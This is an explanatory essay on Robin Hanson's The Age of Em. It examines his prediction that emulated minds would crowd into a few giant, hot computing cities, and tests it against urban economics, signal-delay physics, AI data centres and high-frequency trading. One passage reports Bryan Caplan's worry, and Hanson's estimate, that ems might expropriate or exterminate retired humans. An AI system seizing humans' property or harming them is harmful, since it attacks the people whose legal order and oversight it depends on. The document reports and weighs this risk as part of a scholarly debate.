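# Robin Hanson's prediction of giant, dense cities of emulated minds in The Age of Em

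## What is an em city, and who would live in one?

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, which he calls ems. He predicts that most ems would crowd into a few huge, dense, hot cities consisting mainly of computing hardware, while biological humans would live elsewhere. Oxford University Press published the book in 2016 and a longer revised edition in 2018.

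An em is a computer emulation of one particular person's brain, and would have that person's memories, habits and desires. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to capture its connections and chemistry, model how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson explained the idea to the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by comparing it with the emulators that let a new computer run an old machine's programs. People can write such an emulator without understanding the programs. Hanson argues that engineers could likewise emulate a brain once they know how its cells process signals, without any theory of why the whole brain thinks.

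### The assumptions behind the city

Ems would be cheap to copy, and most of the economics follows from that. A copy starts with the same memories and skills as the original em, then diverges from it. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, gives the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers, which could find one brilliant, hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times. Once employers can do that, the supply of any skill grows as fast as the supply of hardware, and competition pushes pay down towards the cost of keeping a worker running. Hanson estimates that by the time about 1,000 humans have been scanned to compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities.

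Ems could also run at different speeds. A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed, a mega-em at a million times and a milli-em at one thousandth. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. A kilo-em therefore costs about a thousand times as much per day as a human-speed em, but in that day it experiences a thousand days of thought, or about 2.7 years. Since an hour of thought costs about the same at any speed, employers can get work done sooner without paying much more for it. Hanson takes the kilo-em as the typical worker. A retired em with small savings can run slowly for very little money.

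Hanson also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He accepts that strong worldwide limits on copying could keep wages up, but doubts that governments could manage the surveillance needed to enforce them. This doubt is a political judgement, which a reader could reject while accepting everything he writes about brains and computers.

Hanson assumes cheap brain emulation and then applies standard theory from physics, economics and other fields, topic by topic, to work out what a world with ems would look like. Where theory leaves a value open, he picks the most likely or the simplest one. He does not claim great accuracy. Alexander quotes him as expecting the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they hold. He told Horgan that a scenario deserves its own book if it has at least a 1% chance of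 happening.

Hanson expects the necessary technologies within roughly a century, and he expects the em era to last only a year or two. He bases the short duration partly on past growth. Farming economies grew faster than foraging ones, industrial economies grew faster again, and another jump of similar size would bring the economy's doubling time under a month. Three past eras are thin evidence for a law of growth, and Hanson calls the extrapolation a weak clue. His second estimate, based on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in machinery, gives a doubling time of weeks or months. He settles on a doubling time of one month. A two-year era would then hold 24 doublings, enough to multiply output almost 17 million times (the multiplication is not Hanson's). Those two years would feel like two thousand to a kilo-em.

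### Inside the city

A human visitor who reached the middle of an em city would see machinery, with little spent on making it pleasant to look at. Hanson's Overcoming Bias blog post *Em City By Combo Auction* describes the centre as full of computers, most of them running brains, along with the power, cooling, structural support, security, and paths for swapping parts in and out that computers need. Roofs or even domes might cover large districts to control dust and humidity, according to the publisher's abstract of the book's chapter *Infrastructure*.

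Most ems would see virtual surroundings instead of the physical city, working in virtual offices and spending their leisure in places of great beauty. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, quotes Hanson as expecting these spaces to often look like familiar offices, bars, parks and plazas, because human minds know how to behave in such places. When two ems meet, their brains stay where they are and exchange signals, which works as long as the signal delay is too short for either to notice.

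Most ems would descend from a few hundred or a thousand exceptionally productive humans, so vast numbers of workers would share a name and memories of the same childhood. Hanson suggests that ems would work perhaps twelve subjective hours a day and typically have a subjective age of 50 or more. Much of the work would fall to "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day to do a task of perhaps an hour and then end or retire. He expects ems to run at a few common speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, so a city might divide into fast and slow districts. Faster ems would mostly live nearer the centre, although the very fastest would often be at the edge.

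Most work on the outskirts would be physical, with ems in robot bodies mining, harvesting, manufacturing, hauling goods and dumping waste. Most of these bodies would be small, because a faster mind needs a smaller body for control to feel natural. A kilo-em would suit a body about a millimetre tall. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical tasks.

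Hanson puts these cities at the centre of the economy because nearly all workers would live in them. Ems would displace humans in almost all jobs, and an em lives where its hardware is. When a reader on the economics site Econlib asked what the ems would produce, Hanson answered in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces the means of subsistence, which for ems are computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication. Em cities would therefore mostly make the things needed to build and run em cities. This also helps explain why the economy would grow so fast, since factories could make new workers as quickly as other machines. Hanson adds that ems, like people, gain by clustering, and that moving goods even across one city feels so slow to a kilo-em that firms would make most things close to where they use them.

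### The humans outside

According to the abstract of *Infrastructure*, the heat, pressure, shaking and chemicals inside an em city might be more than a human body can stand, in which case safety would keep humans out of most of it. Rent would be another barrier, because a human body and the air, corridors and plumbing it needs take up a lot of space. Space near the centre would be expensive enough to make the city extend high above ground and deep below it. The transport would not suit human passengers either.

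The safety argument is weaker than the rent argument, which doesn't depend on which coolant the city uses. Hanson writes only that the city *may* be toxic, and technicians walk through data centres every day.

The Age of Em describes humans living far from the cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy. They cannot earn wages, because ems do the work for less. But humans own everything at the start, including the land, shares, bonds and patents, and an economy that doubles every month would enrich anyone who owned even a small part of it. The human share of wealth would fall while the total rose fast. People who own nothing would not benefit, and Hanson advises readers to diversify their assets away from wages.

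It is less certain that ems would leave the retirees alone, though Hanson calls it a reasonable hope. Workers today do not kill pensioners and take their property, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial order that everyone relies on. His colleague Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, objected that ems go through so many generations in one human year that small risks add up, and that a 0.5% chance of expropriation per generation comes to around 40% per year. That result requires about 100 generations a year. Kilo-ems with generations of 25 subjective years would go through only 40, which lowers the risk to about 18% by the same formula. Neither man makes this second calculation, and 18% a year is still a high risk for a retiree. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had offered a hope and few guarantees. After they debated in October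 2016, he added in a comment on Econlib that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30% at most.

Caplan also complained that the book gives too little space to biological humans. In a short summary of his views on Econlib, he estimated that they take up about 2% of it, and argued that an author who was really neutral on whether ems are conscious would have given humans roughly half. Hanson replied that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era", so equal treatment would have made a very short book. Caplan found this bizarre. In his rejoinder on Econlib (2016), he pointed out that humans in this story become fabulously rich almost overnight, and asked how that would affect their happiness, families, status games, politics and religion.

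Caplan has the stronger argument in that exchange, and it applies to the cities themselves. If humans begin the era owning most of the land and capital, and their governments write the laws, then humans decide where ems may build and on what terms. Hanson skips over the humans and so overlooks their role as landlords. Caplan says something as simple as zoning could hold back the growth Hanson expects.

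### Would ems come before other AI?

Em cities would form only if ems arrive while there is still work for them to do. Hanson assumes that when they do, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability, which he infers from the field's rate of progress up to the time he wrote. Nobody has a scale for measuring what counts as halfway. It is easier to check whether ems arrive before ordinary software can do most jobs. If the software comes first, employers will have little reason to pay for a whole emulated person.

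At the end of 2026, Hanson's expectation that brain emulation would arrive before other human-level AI looks wrong. AI systems that don't copy anyone's brain now write software, prove new mathematics and finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brain emulation is far from doing any of this. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and a recent map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop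 from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote. The map records how many connections run between neurons, but not how strong each connection is or how each neuron behaves electrically.

The nearest attempt at human scale came in 2024, when a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs (graphics chips that also run most AI). Schons lists the compromises in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time, with perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses. The team extrapolated its wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one author's brain, but the model was not an em of him.

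Schons thinks a first human emulation could come by the late 2040s if things go well, but could also take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an older estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of about even odds by 2064. So emulations may well arrive within Hanson's century. A bigger difficulty for his prediction is that the first ones may not be copies of particular people. Schons expects them to be generic brains, pieced together from data on many individuals, and an employer who wants a thousand copies of one outstanding programmer would have little use for those.

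*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a LessWrong memo written with help from an AI model, forecasts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. It considers emulation unlikely to come first. Most existing brain models also keep their connections fixed. An emulation of that sort might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn, and even a spur has to last an hour. The memo estimates that one emulation at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. If hardware needs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, then taking the memo's middle figure of 20,000, a single kilo-em would need 20 million, half of the memo's forecast for the whole world at the end of 2026. (This calculation appears in neither source.) Hanson assumes far cheaper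 computers, so this does not refute him, but an em on today's hardware would be too expensive to supply the cheap labour his wage argument requires.

AI may well speed up emulation. Schons describes a neuron-tracing tool from Google that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. But if AI helps in this way, ems will arrive in a world that already has capable AI, whereas Hanson expects ems to come first.

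Part of Hanson's prediction does not depend on ems. Closely packed computers give off heat and need power and structural support whatever software they run. If their owners gain by having them near one another, central space becomes expensive and the hardware there gets denser and taller. Rent and safety would keep humans out of such a city, as they would in an em city, and humans would lose their wages to any AI that did their jobs more cheaply.

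A city of other AI software instead of ems would lack the virtual offices and parks, the subsistence wages and the slow retirements. Hanson's way of estimating the city's size would also fail, because he measures tolerable signal delay against human reaction times, and a program that never holds a conversation has no such threshold. More importantly, his reason for crowding together might not apply, since it rests on economists' finding that people become more productive near many others. Software might gain in the same way, or it might work just as well spread across a continent, and evidence about human cities cannot settle which. Caplan thinks ems would differ only modestly from other AI in any case, because employers would copy the most docile, robot-like humans. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like. His argument for dense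 cities depends on his being right about this, because his evidence comes from places full of ordinary people.

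## Why would most ems gather in a few giant cities?

Hanson starts from the usual economic explanation of city size. People and firms get more done when many others are nearby, and economists call these gains agglomeration economies. Size also brings losses from crime, disease and slow journeys, and a city tends to stop growing when the losses catch up with the gains. *The Economics of Urban Density* (Duranton and Puga, 2020) explains that theorists expect the gains to grow faster at first but the losses to exceed them eventually. Hanson thinks ems would avoid most of the largest loss, so their cities could become far bigger before they stopped growing.

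### What size gains and what it costs

By Hanson's figures, a city with twice the population of another produces about 10% more per person. It also has 21% more patents per person and uses 11% less road and 9% less electrical cable per person. But it has 12% more crime and 17% more AIDS cases per person, and its congestion costs are 34% higher. Most of these numbers match results that Luís Bettencourt and colleagues published in 2007. Michael Goff's *Urban Scaling* reviews those results along with later work that found much smaller effects.

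Congestion costs grow fastest as cities get larger. Hanson doesn't do this calculation, but if his rates held from a city of 10 million to one of a trillion (about 16.6 doublings), output per head would rise about 4.9 times and congestion costs per head about 130 times. Congestion costs that took up 4% of output in the smaller city would then take up all the output of the larger one. At those rates, no human city could get anywhere near a trillion people.

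Ems avoid most of this because their virtual meetings involve no travel. An em that does need to move, perhaps to be nearer to new colleagues, can travel as data down a communication line. Ems would also avoid waiting for lifts and riding in them, which takes a typical tenant of a high-rise building 23 minutes a day, about as long as a one-way commute, according to an estimate cited by Duranton and Puga. Brookings' *Poor mobility limits productivity benefits of cities* reports that each extra driver weakens agglomeration economies, the gains from city size, for firms across the whole city. Hanson concludes that virtual meetings could plausibly tip the balance towards much larger cities.

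Hanson also expects crime and disease to fall, since well-designed computers can resist theft, assault and infection. This is optimistic, because his chapter summaries also say that most ems would fear mind-theft, in which someone copies an em without permission and can enslave or torture the copy. But a thief who works over a network gains little from living in the victim's city, so mind-theft of this kind need not get worse as cities grow.

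Large cities would still have other drawbacks. Goods and spare parts would have to cross the city, communication lines could get congested, a larger city would be harder to cool, and central land would be more expensive. Duranton and Puga report a French estimate that land prices at the centre rise by about 0.3% for each 1% of extra population, which would make central land in a city of a trillion about 32 times as expensive as in a city of 10 million. An em needs so little room that it might still pay less rent than a human does.

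### From villages to a handful of giants

The balance between the gains and losses of larger towns has shifted before. In the farming era most people lived in communities of around a thousand, because larger towns suffered more from crime, disease and the cost of transport. Towns of any given size held, in total, only about 75% as many people as towns half that size. A city of a million is ten doublings larger than a village of a thousand, so at that rate cities of that size would have held about six people for every hundred in such villages.

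In rich countries today, if towns and cities are grouped into size classes that each double the one before, roughly equal numbers of people live in each class, from towns of a few thousand up to the largest city that the nation's population allows. Hanson expects ems to live disproportionately in the larger classes. As an illustration (not Hanson's), if each class held only a third more ems than the one before, more than half of all ems would live in the three largest classes. Hanson goes further and suggests that most ems might live in a handful of huge, dense cities, or even in a single one.

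Hanson expects cities and nations to merge, leaving only a few huge nations that matter, because a city that holds a large share of the world's workers is in effect a nation. Other nations would have to allow this, and Hanson has suggested that some of today's largest cities may be limited by their neighbours' reluctance to lose business to them. Ems could emigrate easily by cable, but a government that saw its whole economy leaving might cut the cable.

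Hanson also predicts giant communities by extrapolating from past community sizes, without considering congestion. In the Overcoming Bias post *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, he notes that foragers lived in bands of about thirty, farmers in villages of about a thousand, and people today in metropolitan areas of about a million. Each figure is roughly the square of the one before. Squaring again gives a community of about a trillion in the next era, with a range from ten billion to a hundred trillion.

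The squaring pattern is based on only three points, and so two steps, and Hanson admits that good data on farming communities are hard to find. The pattern also depends on counting individuals. If we count households of five instead, the sizes become 6, 200 and 200,000, and squaring one no longer gives the next. Hanson accepts that the trend must break down at some point, since the era after the ems would need communities of a trillion trillion. He says he had already estimated about a trillion from how little space ems need and how little they would travel. The prediction has to rest on that reasoning, because the squaring pattern gives it almost no support. His slides describe "billions of ems in a few big city-states", which could be hundreds of times fewer.

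### How much does size really raise productivity?

Economists usually express the gain from size as an elasticity, the percentage rise in productivity that goes with a 1% rise in population. Doubling the population multiplies productivity by two raised to the power of the elasticity, so Hanson's 10% gain per doubling corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.14. This is about right for output per head in American cities. Goff cites a 2013 study of 942 of them that found a gain of just under 11% per doubling. Average wages in American metropolitan areas rise less, by 4.0% per doubling (an elasticity of 0.057), according to Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias (2024) in *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*.

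Neither figure shows how much of the difference the city causes, because able people tend to move to big cities and would earn more anywhere. In *Location, Location, Location*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2023) used earnings records for about 110 million American workers. They followed the same people from one employer to another to separate what a worker brings to a job from what the workplace adds. They found that half or more of the extra pay in larger places came from the workers. Accounting for this sorting lowers the figures for other rich countries as well. In *The role of urban agglomerations for economic and productivity growth*, the raw elasticity across metropolitan areas in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 0.12, close to Hanson's, but it falls to between 0.02 and 0.05 for comparable workers.

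In *The Global Value of Cities*, Bhalothia, Engelstad and colleagues (2025) used job histories for 513 million workers and attributed 45–73% of wage differences between cities in the same country to the cities themselves, rather than to differences between their workers. Works in Progress' *Agglomeration benefits are here to stay* makes a similar argument against commentators who concluded from research on worker sorting that location hardly matters.

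The largest survey of the evidence puts the gain well below Hanson's figure. Donovan, de Graaff and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling urban advantages*, pooled 6,684 estimates from 294 studies and concluded that the elasticity is probably between 0.015 and 0.039. They also found that published results tend to be too high. Duranton and Puga give a consensus figure of 0.04 for density, not population. In American cities density rises only about half as fast as population, so their figure implies about 0.02 for population. But if a trillion ems fitted into the area of a city of 10 million people, density would rise as fast as population and the full 0.04 would apply.

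Some recent estimates are higher. Firms pay for a productive location through rent as well as wages, so Ahlfeldt, Heblich and colleagues (2026) built an index of German commercial rents in *The price of productivity*. A summary of their work, *Why Urban Productivity Premiums Are Up to 50% Larger Than Previously Estimated*, puts the elasticity for wages and rents combined at 0.04 to 0.06. In Norway, Stokke finds an average elasticity of 0.026, with higher values in industries rich in intangible capital, which knowledge work depends on. Most ems would do office work, so the higher figures may suit them better.

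The estimates diverge as follows when applied to a city that grows from 10 million to a trillion inhabitants. The calculation in the last column does not appear in any of the sources.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Gain per doubling | Output per head at a trillion, relative to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's 10% | 0.14 | 10% | 4.9 times |
| Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, raw US wages | 0.057 | 4.0% | 1.9 times |
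| Ahlfeldt and colleagues, wages and rents | 0.04–0.06 | 2.8–4.2% | 1.6–2.0 times |
| Duranton and Puga, by density | 0.04 | 2.8% | 1.6 times |
| Donovan and colleagues, pooled studies | 0.015–0.039 | 1.0–2.7% | 1.2–1.6 times |

Hanson's argument could still hold at the low figures, because a city only needs its gains to exceed its costs. In an economy as competitive as the one he describes, an edge of 2 or 3% per doubling could decide where firms build. But the costs of cooling, security and rent matter much more when the gains are small. If the larger city produced 4.9 times as much per head, it could spend almost 80% of its output on the extra costs of size and still match the smaller one. At 1.6 times it could spend only about 37%, and at the bottom of Donovan's range about 16%.

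The calculation also extrapolates far beyond its data. According to the OECD figures, a worker in Madrid, with 6 million people, is nearly 15% more productive than a similar worker in Toledo, with 120,000. Those two populations are less than six doublings apart, while Hanson's figure of a trillion is more than sixteen doublings above a city of 10 million. Goff also describes several results suggesting that the pattern may already change among the largest existing cities.

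Copying might also make large cities less useful to ems, and evidence from human cities can't settle whether it would. Duranton and Puga sort the sources of agglomeration gains into sharing, matching and learning. Firms in large cities share suppliers and infrastructure, employers find suitable workers more easily, and people learn skills and ideas from one another. Ems could do much of the matching and learning without a large city. An employer in a small city could order a copy of the right programmer instead of searching for her. In research that Duranton and Puga describe, about half the gain from working in a dense city came from experience that workers accumulated there and kept when they left. Copies of an em with that experience could work in a thousand small cities at once.

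The extra patents also matter less, because Hanson expects innovation to contribute less to growth in the em era than it does now.

### Would cheap communication scatter ems instead?

Readers of Hanson's blog objected that ems who can meet without travelling may not need cities. Hanson replied that communication is a form of transport. As long as it takes less money or time between ems who are closer together, they have a reason to clump. He added that physical closeness would still bring gains, and that tightly clustered data centres are cities.

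History partly supports Hanson's prediction. Victorian writers expected railways and telegraphs to make cities obsolete, and in 1997 Frances Cairncross expected telecommunications to make them less important, but big cities have continued to attract people. Goff cites phone records from Portugal and the United Kingdom in which calls per person rose by about 7% with each doubling of a city's population. Calls seem to accompany local contact more than they replace it. Firms also still pay heavily for central locations. Ahlfeldt and colleagues find that commercial rents in large German labour markets fall by 17% with each kilometre from the business district.

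But humans use the phone alongside meetings in person, which are still better for many purposes. For an em, a virtual meeting with someone across the city is as good as one with a neighbour, unless the delay is long enough to notice. Hanson's reply shows that closeness has some value, but not that it has much. An em at human speed would barely notice the delay to a colleague hundreds of kilometres away, and could work from almost anywhere with cheap power. Fast ems have a stronger reason to gather, because much shorter delays would bother them. One of Hanson's readers expected someone to compare them with high-frequency traders, who put their computers next to the stock exchange to save tiny fractions of a second. The comparison is a good one, though few firms today need to be that close to anything.

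Cheaper transport may also weaken clustering. Donovan and colleagues find that the gains from clustering in manufacturing have fallen in recent decades, possibly because freight became cheaper and environmental rules stricter. If cheaper freight gave factories less reason to locate in cities, cheaper travel for minds might do the same for offices. Hanson's argument needs the drawbacks of city size to shrink faster than the benefits, and virtual meetings could reduce both.

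Goff made a related argument about human cities in 2026. People live near each other partly to learn what others know, and AI offers that knowledge without the need for another person. He cites a study of about 5,000 customer support agents, in which an AI tool raised productivity by 14% overall, by 34% for novices and hardly at all for experienced staff. The tool seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents, which novices might otherwise pick up from colleagues nearby. Goff predicts that by 2035 the elasticity of output per head with respect to city size will have fallen by at least 0.01 from its 2025 level. He expects research to stay concentrated for longer, because remote teams are less likely to make breakthroughs.

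Goff sets aside AI that replaces human labour altogether, so he is not forecasting where ems would live, but his mechanism would still apply to them. A small em city could keep copies of the best experts in every field to answer questions locally. Their knowledge would go out of date as the originals learned more, so the city would need fresh copies. This would favour one large city only if sending those copies cost more than ems saved by living somewhere cheaper.

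### Does AI computing cluster today?

AI data centres already house minds of a sort that communicate only by electronic signals, so their locations offer a rough test of Hanson's prediction. Companies do build enormous single sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that the chips running there match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity, or about 1.1 million H100s.

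Even so, Colossus 2 would hold just under 3% of the roughly 40 million H100s' worth of computing that the LessWrong memo on brain emulation forecasts worldwide at the end of 2026. (Neither source makes this comparison.) No city today holds much more than half a percent of humanity, so AI computing is already more concentrated than people are, but a handful of places are still far from holding most of it. China's largest sites don't form a single cluster either. Horinger had used about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold, and Cottier and Bye name two other sites, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed it.

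Power explains some of this spread. Huawei is drawing on China's abundant energy to build its data centres, and years ago one of Hanson's readers pointed out that companies such as Google were choosing sites near dams or in Iceland for cheap power and cooling. A company that needs hundreds of megawatts at short notice has to look beyond the places that already have many data centres. Developers can also split some work between sites, as Google did in 2023 when it trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on chips in several data centres. Chips that constantly exchange data still benefit from being in the same building, which favours large buildings, but those buildings don't have to be in the same city.

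Today's AI is an imperfect stand-in for ems. Most of it serves human users, who don't notice short delays, while Hanson's typical worker would spend all day in conversation with others who think a thousand times faster than we do. For such workers, avoiding the delays caused by distance might justify the expense of bringing power into a city. National borders would be a harder obstacle than power. American export controls are one reason that Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's, and China has responded by building its own data centres with its own chips. So long as governments treat computing as a strategic asset, each large power has a reason to keep some of it within its borders, even if a single city would be more productive.

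## How does the speed of thought limit the size of a city?

Signals between ems can't travel faster than light, and a faster em experiences more subjective time while it waits for a reply. Fast ems therefore have to be closer together for a conversation to feel natural. Hanson assumes that a meeting works well if the subjective signal delay is shorter than human reaction time, and concludes that kilo-ems, which run a thousand times as fast as humans, need to be within 15 km of each other.

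### The meeting distance

The 15 km figure corresponds to a reaction time of about a tenth of a second, in which light travels 30,000 km. The signal has to go out and the reply has to come back, so two ems at human speed can be at most 15,000 km apart. An em that runs a thousand times as fast has a thousandth of the time to spare. In general:

meeting distance = (speed of light × reaction time) ÷ (2 × speed-up)

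The table applies this formula to a range of speeds. Its last column gives the subjective duration of a 15 km drive at 50 km/h, which takes 18 minutes by the clock.

| Speed relative to a human | Meeting distance at light speed | Meeting distance in glass fibre | How long a 15 km drive feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 10,000 km | 18 minutes |
| 16 | 940 km | 630 km | 4.8 hours |
| 256 | 59 km | 39 km | 3.2 days |
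| 1,000 (kilo-em) | 15 km | 10 km | 12.5 days |
| 4,100 | 3.7 km | 2.4 km | 51 days |
| 1 million (mega-em) | 15 m | 10 m | 34 years |
| 16 million | 0.9 m | 0.6 m | 550 years |

After rounding, the light-speed distances match those in Hanson's slides: about 940 km at 16 times human speed, 60 km at 256 times, 4 km at 4,100 times and 1 m at 16 million times. An em at human speed could chat with colleagues on most of the planet, but a mega-em could chat only with those in the same large room. To a mega-em, light would seem to travel at 300 metres a second, which the online essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* compares to the speed of a jetliner.

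Real networks would shorten these distances. Light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which cuts a kilo-em's range to 10 km, and cables rarely run in straight lines. Switching equipment adds further delay. A kilo-em has only 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a signal and its reply. *When Finance Meets Physics* (Angel, 2014) reports that the Nasdaq stock exchange advertised average response times of less than 100 microseconds in 2013. Equipment that took nearly that long would leave almost no time for a kilo-em's signal to travel.

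But a tenth of a second is a strict standard, and people put up with longer delays on many video calls. The engineer Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, allows two subjective seconds for a round trip. This makes every distance in the table 20 times as long, so a kilo-em could talk to others 300 km away. For a kilo-em, the delay starts to be annoying at roughly 15 km, but conversation is still possible beyond that.

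An em has three options for talking to someone further away. The simplest is to accept the pauses, which would last one subjective second for two kilo-ems 150 km apart. The em could also move its mind to hardware closer to the other em, if it can afford the rent there. Or both ems could slow down for the meeting. At 150 km they would have to drop to 100 times human speed, and an hour's conversation would then take 36 seconds of real time instead of 3.6. A kilo-em colleague who kept working would get through ten subjective hours in that time, most of an em's working day.

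### Why not run faster?

Hardware would allow ems to run much faster than a kilo-em. In the book's chapter *Scales*, Hanson estimates the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which the cost of running an em is still nearly proportional to its speed. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of those switching cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, the emulation could run about a million times as fast as a brain. Limits on energy and cooling could lower the top cheap speed.

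Hanson bases his estimate of an em's typical speed on the length of a career. In *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he told io9 that minds grow inflexible with experience, which limits a useful career to perhaps several subjective centuries. The economy would double so quickly that a slow em's job would change before its career ended. Running about a thousand times as fast as a human would fit a career into one doubling.

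The estimate is rough. A month lasts about 83 subjective years for a kilo-em, and fitting a 300-year career into a month would require about 3,600 times human speed. That is still within Hanson's range, since the chapter *Variations* puts the common speed within a factor of four of 1,000. Across that range, the meeting distance falls from 60 km at the slow end to under 4 km at the fast end, and the area within reach differs by a factor of 256. The estimate also depends heavily on economic growth. If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, an em could fit the same 83-year career into one doubling at only 83 times human speed and talk comfortably across 180 km.

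A faster em also has fewer others within reach, which is a second reason not to run faster. Hanson gives no formula for this, but his assumptions allow a rough calculation. Doubling an em's speed halves its meeting distance, so in a city that extends equally in all three dimensions, the volume within reach falls to an eighth. If each em also needs twice as much hardware and the hardware is no denser, each unit of volume holds half as many ems, and the number within reach falls to a sixteenth. In a city of fixed height, the number falls to an eighth, as long as the meeting distance is still greater than the height.

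Suppose a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, can reach a trillion others in a fully three-dimensional city. If every em ran eight times as fast, each could reach about 240 million others, and at a million times human speed, each could reach about one other.

Since nobody talks to a trillion people, losing most of a trillion potential partners would matter mainly if the right partner were often among those lost. Suppose an em's output rises with the number of ems within reach as output per head rises with city size. At Hanson's 10% gain per doubling, a 16-fold drop in that number would cut output per subjective hour by about a third. At the elasticity of 0.04 that Duranton and Puga give, the cut would be about a tenth. Running faster would be worthwhile only if the benefit of finishing sooner at least made up for this loss.

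Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because one fast em can coordinate many tasks that would otherwise require several ems to keep consulting one another. A fast boss can also supervise more subordinates. Hanson suggests that a very fast em, or a small team of them, might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system. Ems that control small, quick machinery also need fast reactions, regardless of how speed affects their social lives.

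An em that can cheaply swap to slower hardware could also weaken the trade-off by working alone at very high speed and slowing down only for meetings. This would suit a programmer who consults others once a subjective month, but not someone who spends all day in meetings. The meeting distance therefore limits some occupations much more than others.

Over the em era, the size of cities might limit the speed of thought more than the reverse. Hanson writes in *Variations* that typical em speeds may slowly decline, because cities would grow with the economy and signals would take longer to cross them.

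### Who lives where

Ems would cluster at a few common speeds because those who work together need to keep pace with one another. Hanson gives the ratio between neighbouring speeds as eight on his book's website and sixteen in his slides. Neither ratio follows from the physics of signal delay. With a ratio of eight, the meeting distance would be about 1.9 km for the next group faster than the kilo-ems and 120 km for the next group slower. With a ratio of sixteen, the distances would be about 940 m and 240 km.

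Hanson expects ems whose tasks depend most on others to join the faster ones in the city centre. Speed may draw ems there because of geometry, though this version of the argument isn't his. In a flat, circular city with a radius of 15 km and ems spread evenly across it, a kilo-em at the centre can talk comfortably to everyone, but one at the edge can reach only about 39% of the population. An em at 500 times human speed or less can reach everyone from anywhere, so it has little reason to pay central rents. A mega-em can reach only its immediate neighbours wherever it lives, so it gains little from being in the centre unless the hardware there is much denser. This may be why Hanson often puts the very fastest ems at the edge. Factories on the outskirts would also employ some of these very fast ems to control small machines.

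Physical travel would almost disappear for office workers. A drive across 15 km would take a kilo-em 12.5 subjective days, and a ten-hour flight would take more than a subjective year. Ems would still need to move hardware sometimes, and a kilo-em might wait two subjective weeks for a spare part from the other side of the city. Such waits would encourage local production, and Hanson thinks they would also leave ems with little interest in space travel.

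### Traders who already pay to be close

High-frequency trading is the best existing test of whether signal delay makes computers cluster. Trading firms pay for colocation, which is space in the same building as an exchange's matching engine, the system that pairs buyers with sellers. *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order-matching, reports that colocation can give a firm a lead of 100 to 200 milliseconds over distant competitors, and that firms can now exploit leads of a few hundred nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

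Angel, a finance professor who also sat on the boards of two stock exchanges, points out that brokers have crowded around exchanges for centuries, even when runners carried their orders. If regulators banned colocation, he argues, firms would rent space from another landlord as close to the exchange as they could get. Faster communication therefore made it worth paying to be even closer, rather than leading these firms to spread out, as Hanson's argument requires.

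But the traders have not gathered in one place. *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (Tivnan, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2019) describes matching engines at four sites in northern New Jersey: Mahwah, Secaucus, Weehawken and Carteret. Mahwah and Carteret are almost 56 km apart, so a round trip by fibre takes about 545 microseconds. A kilo-em would experience that as more than half a second, too long for comfortable conversation by Hanson's standard.

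The separation costs traders money. Tivnan and colleagues compared two kinds of price feed for 30 large American stocks during 2016 and found that their prices differed more than 120 million times. About 22% of trades took place while the prices differed, and traders lost at least $160 million in missed opportunities. The delay between sites causes only some of these differences, because the feeds also process prices at different speeds.

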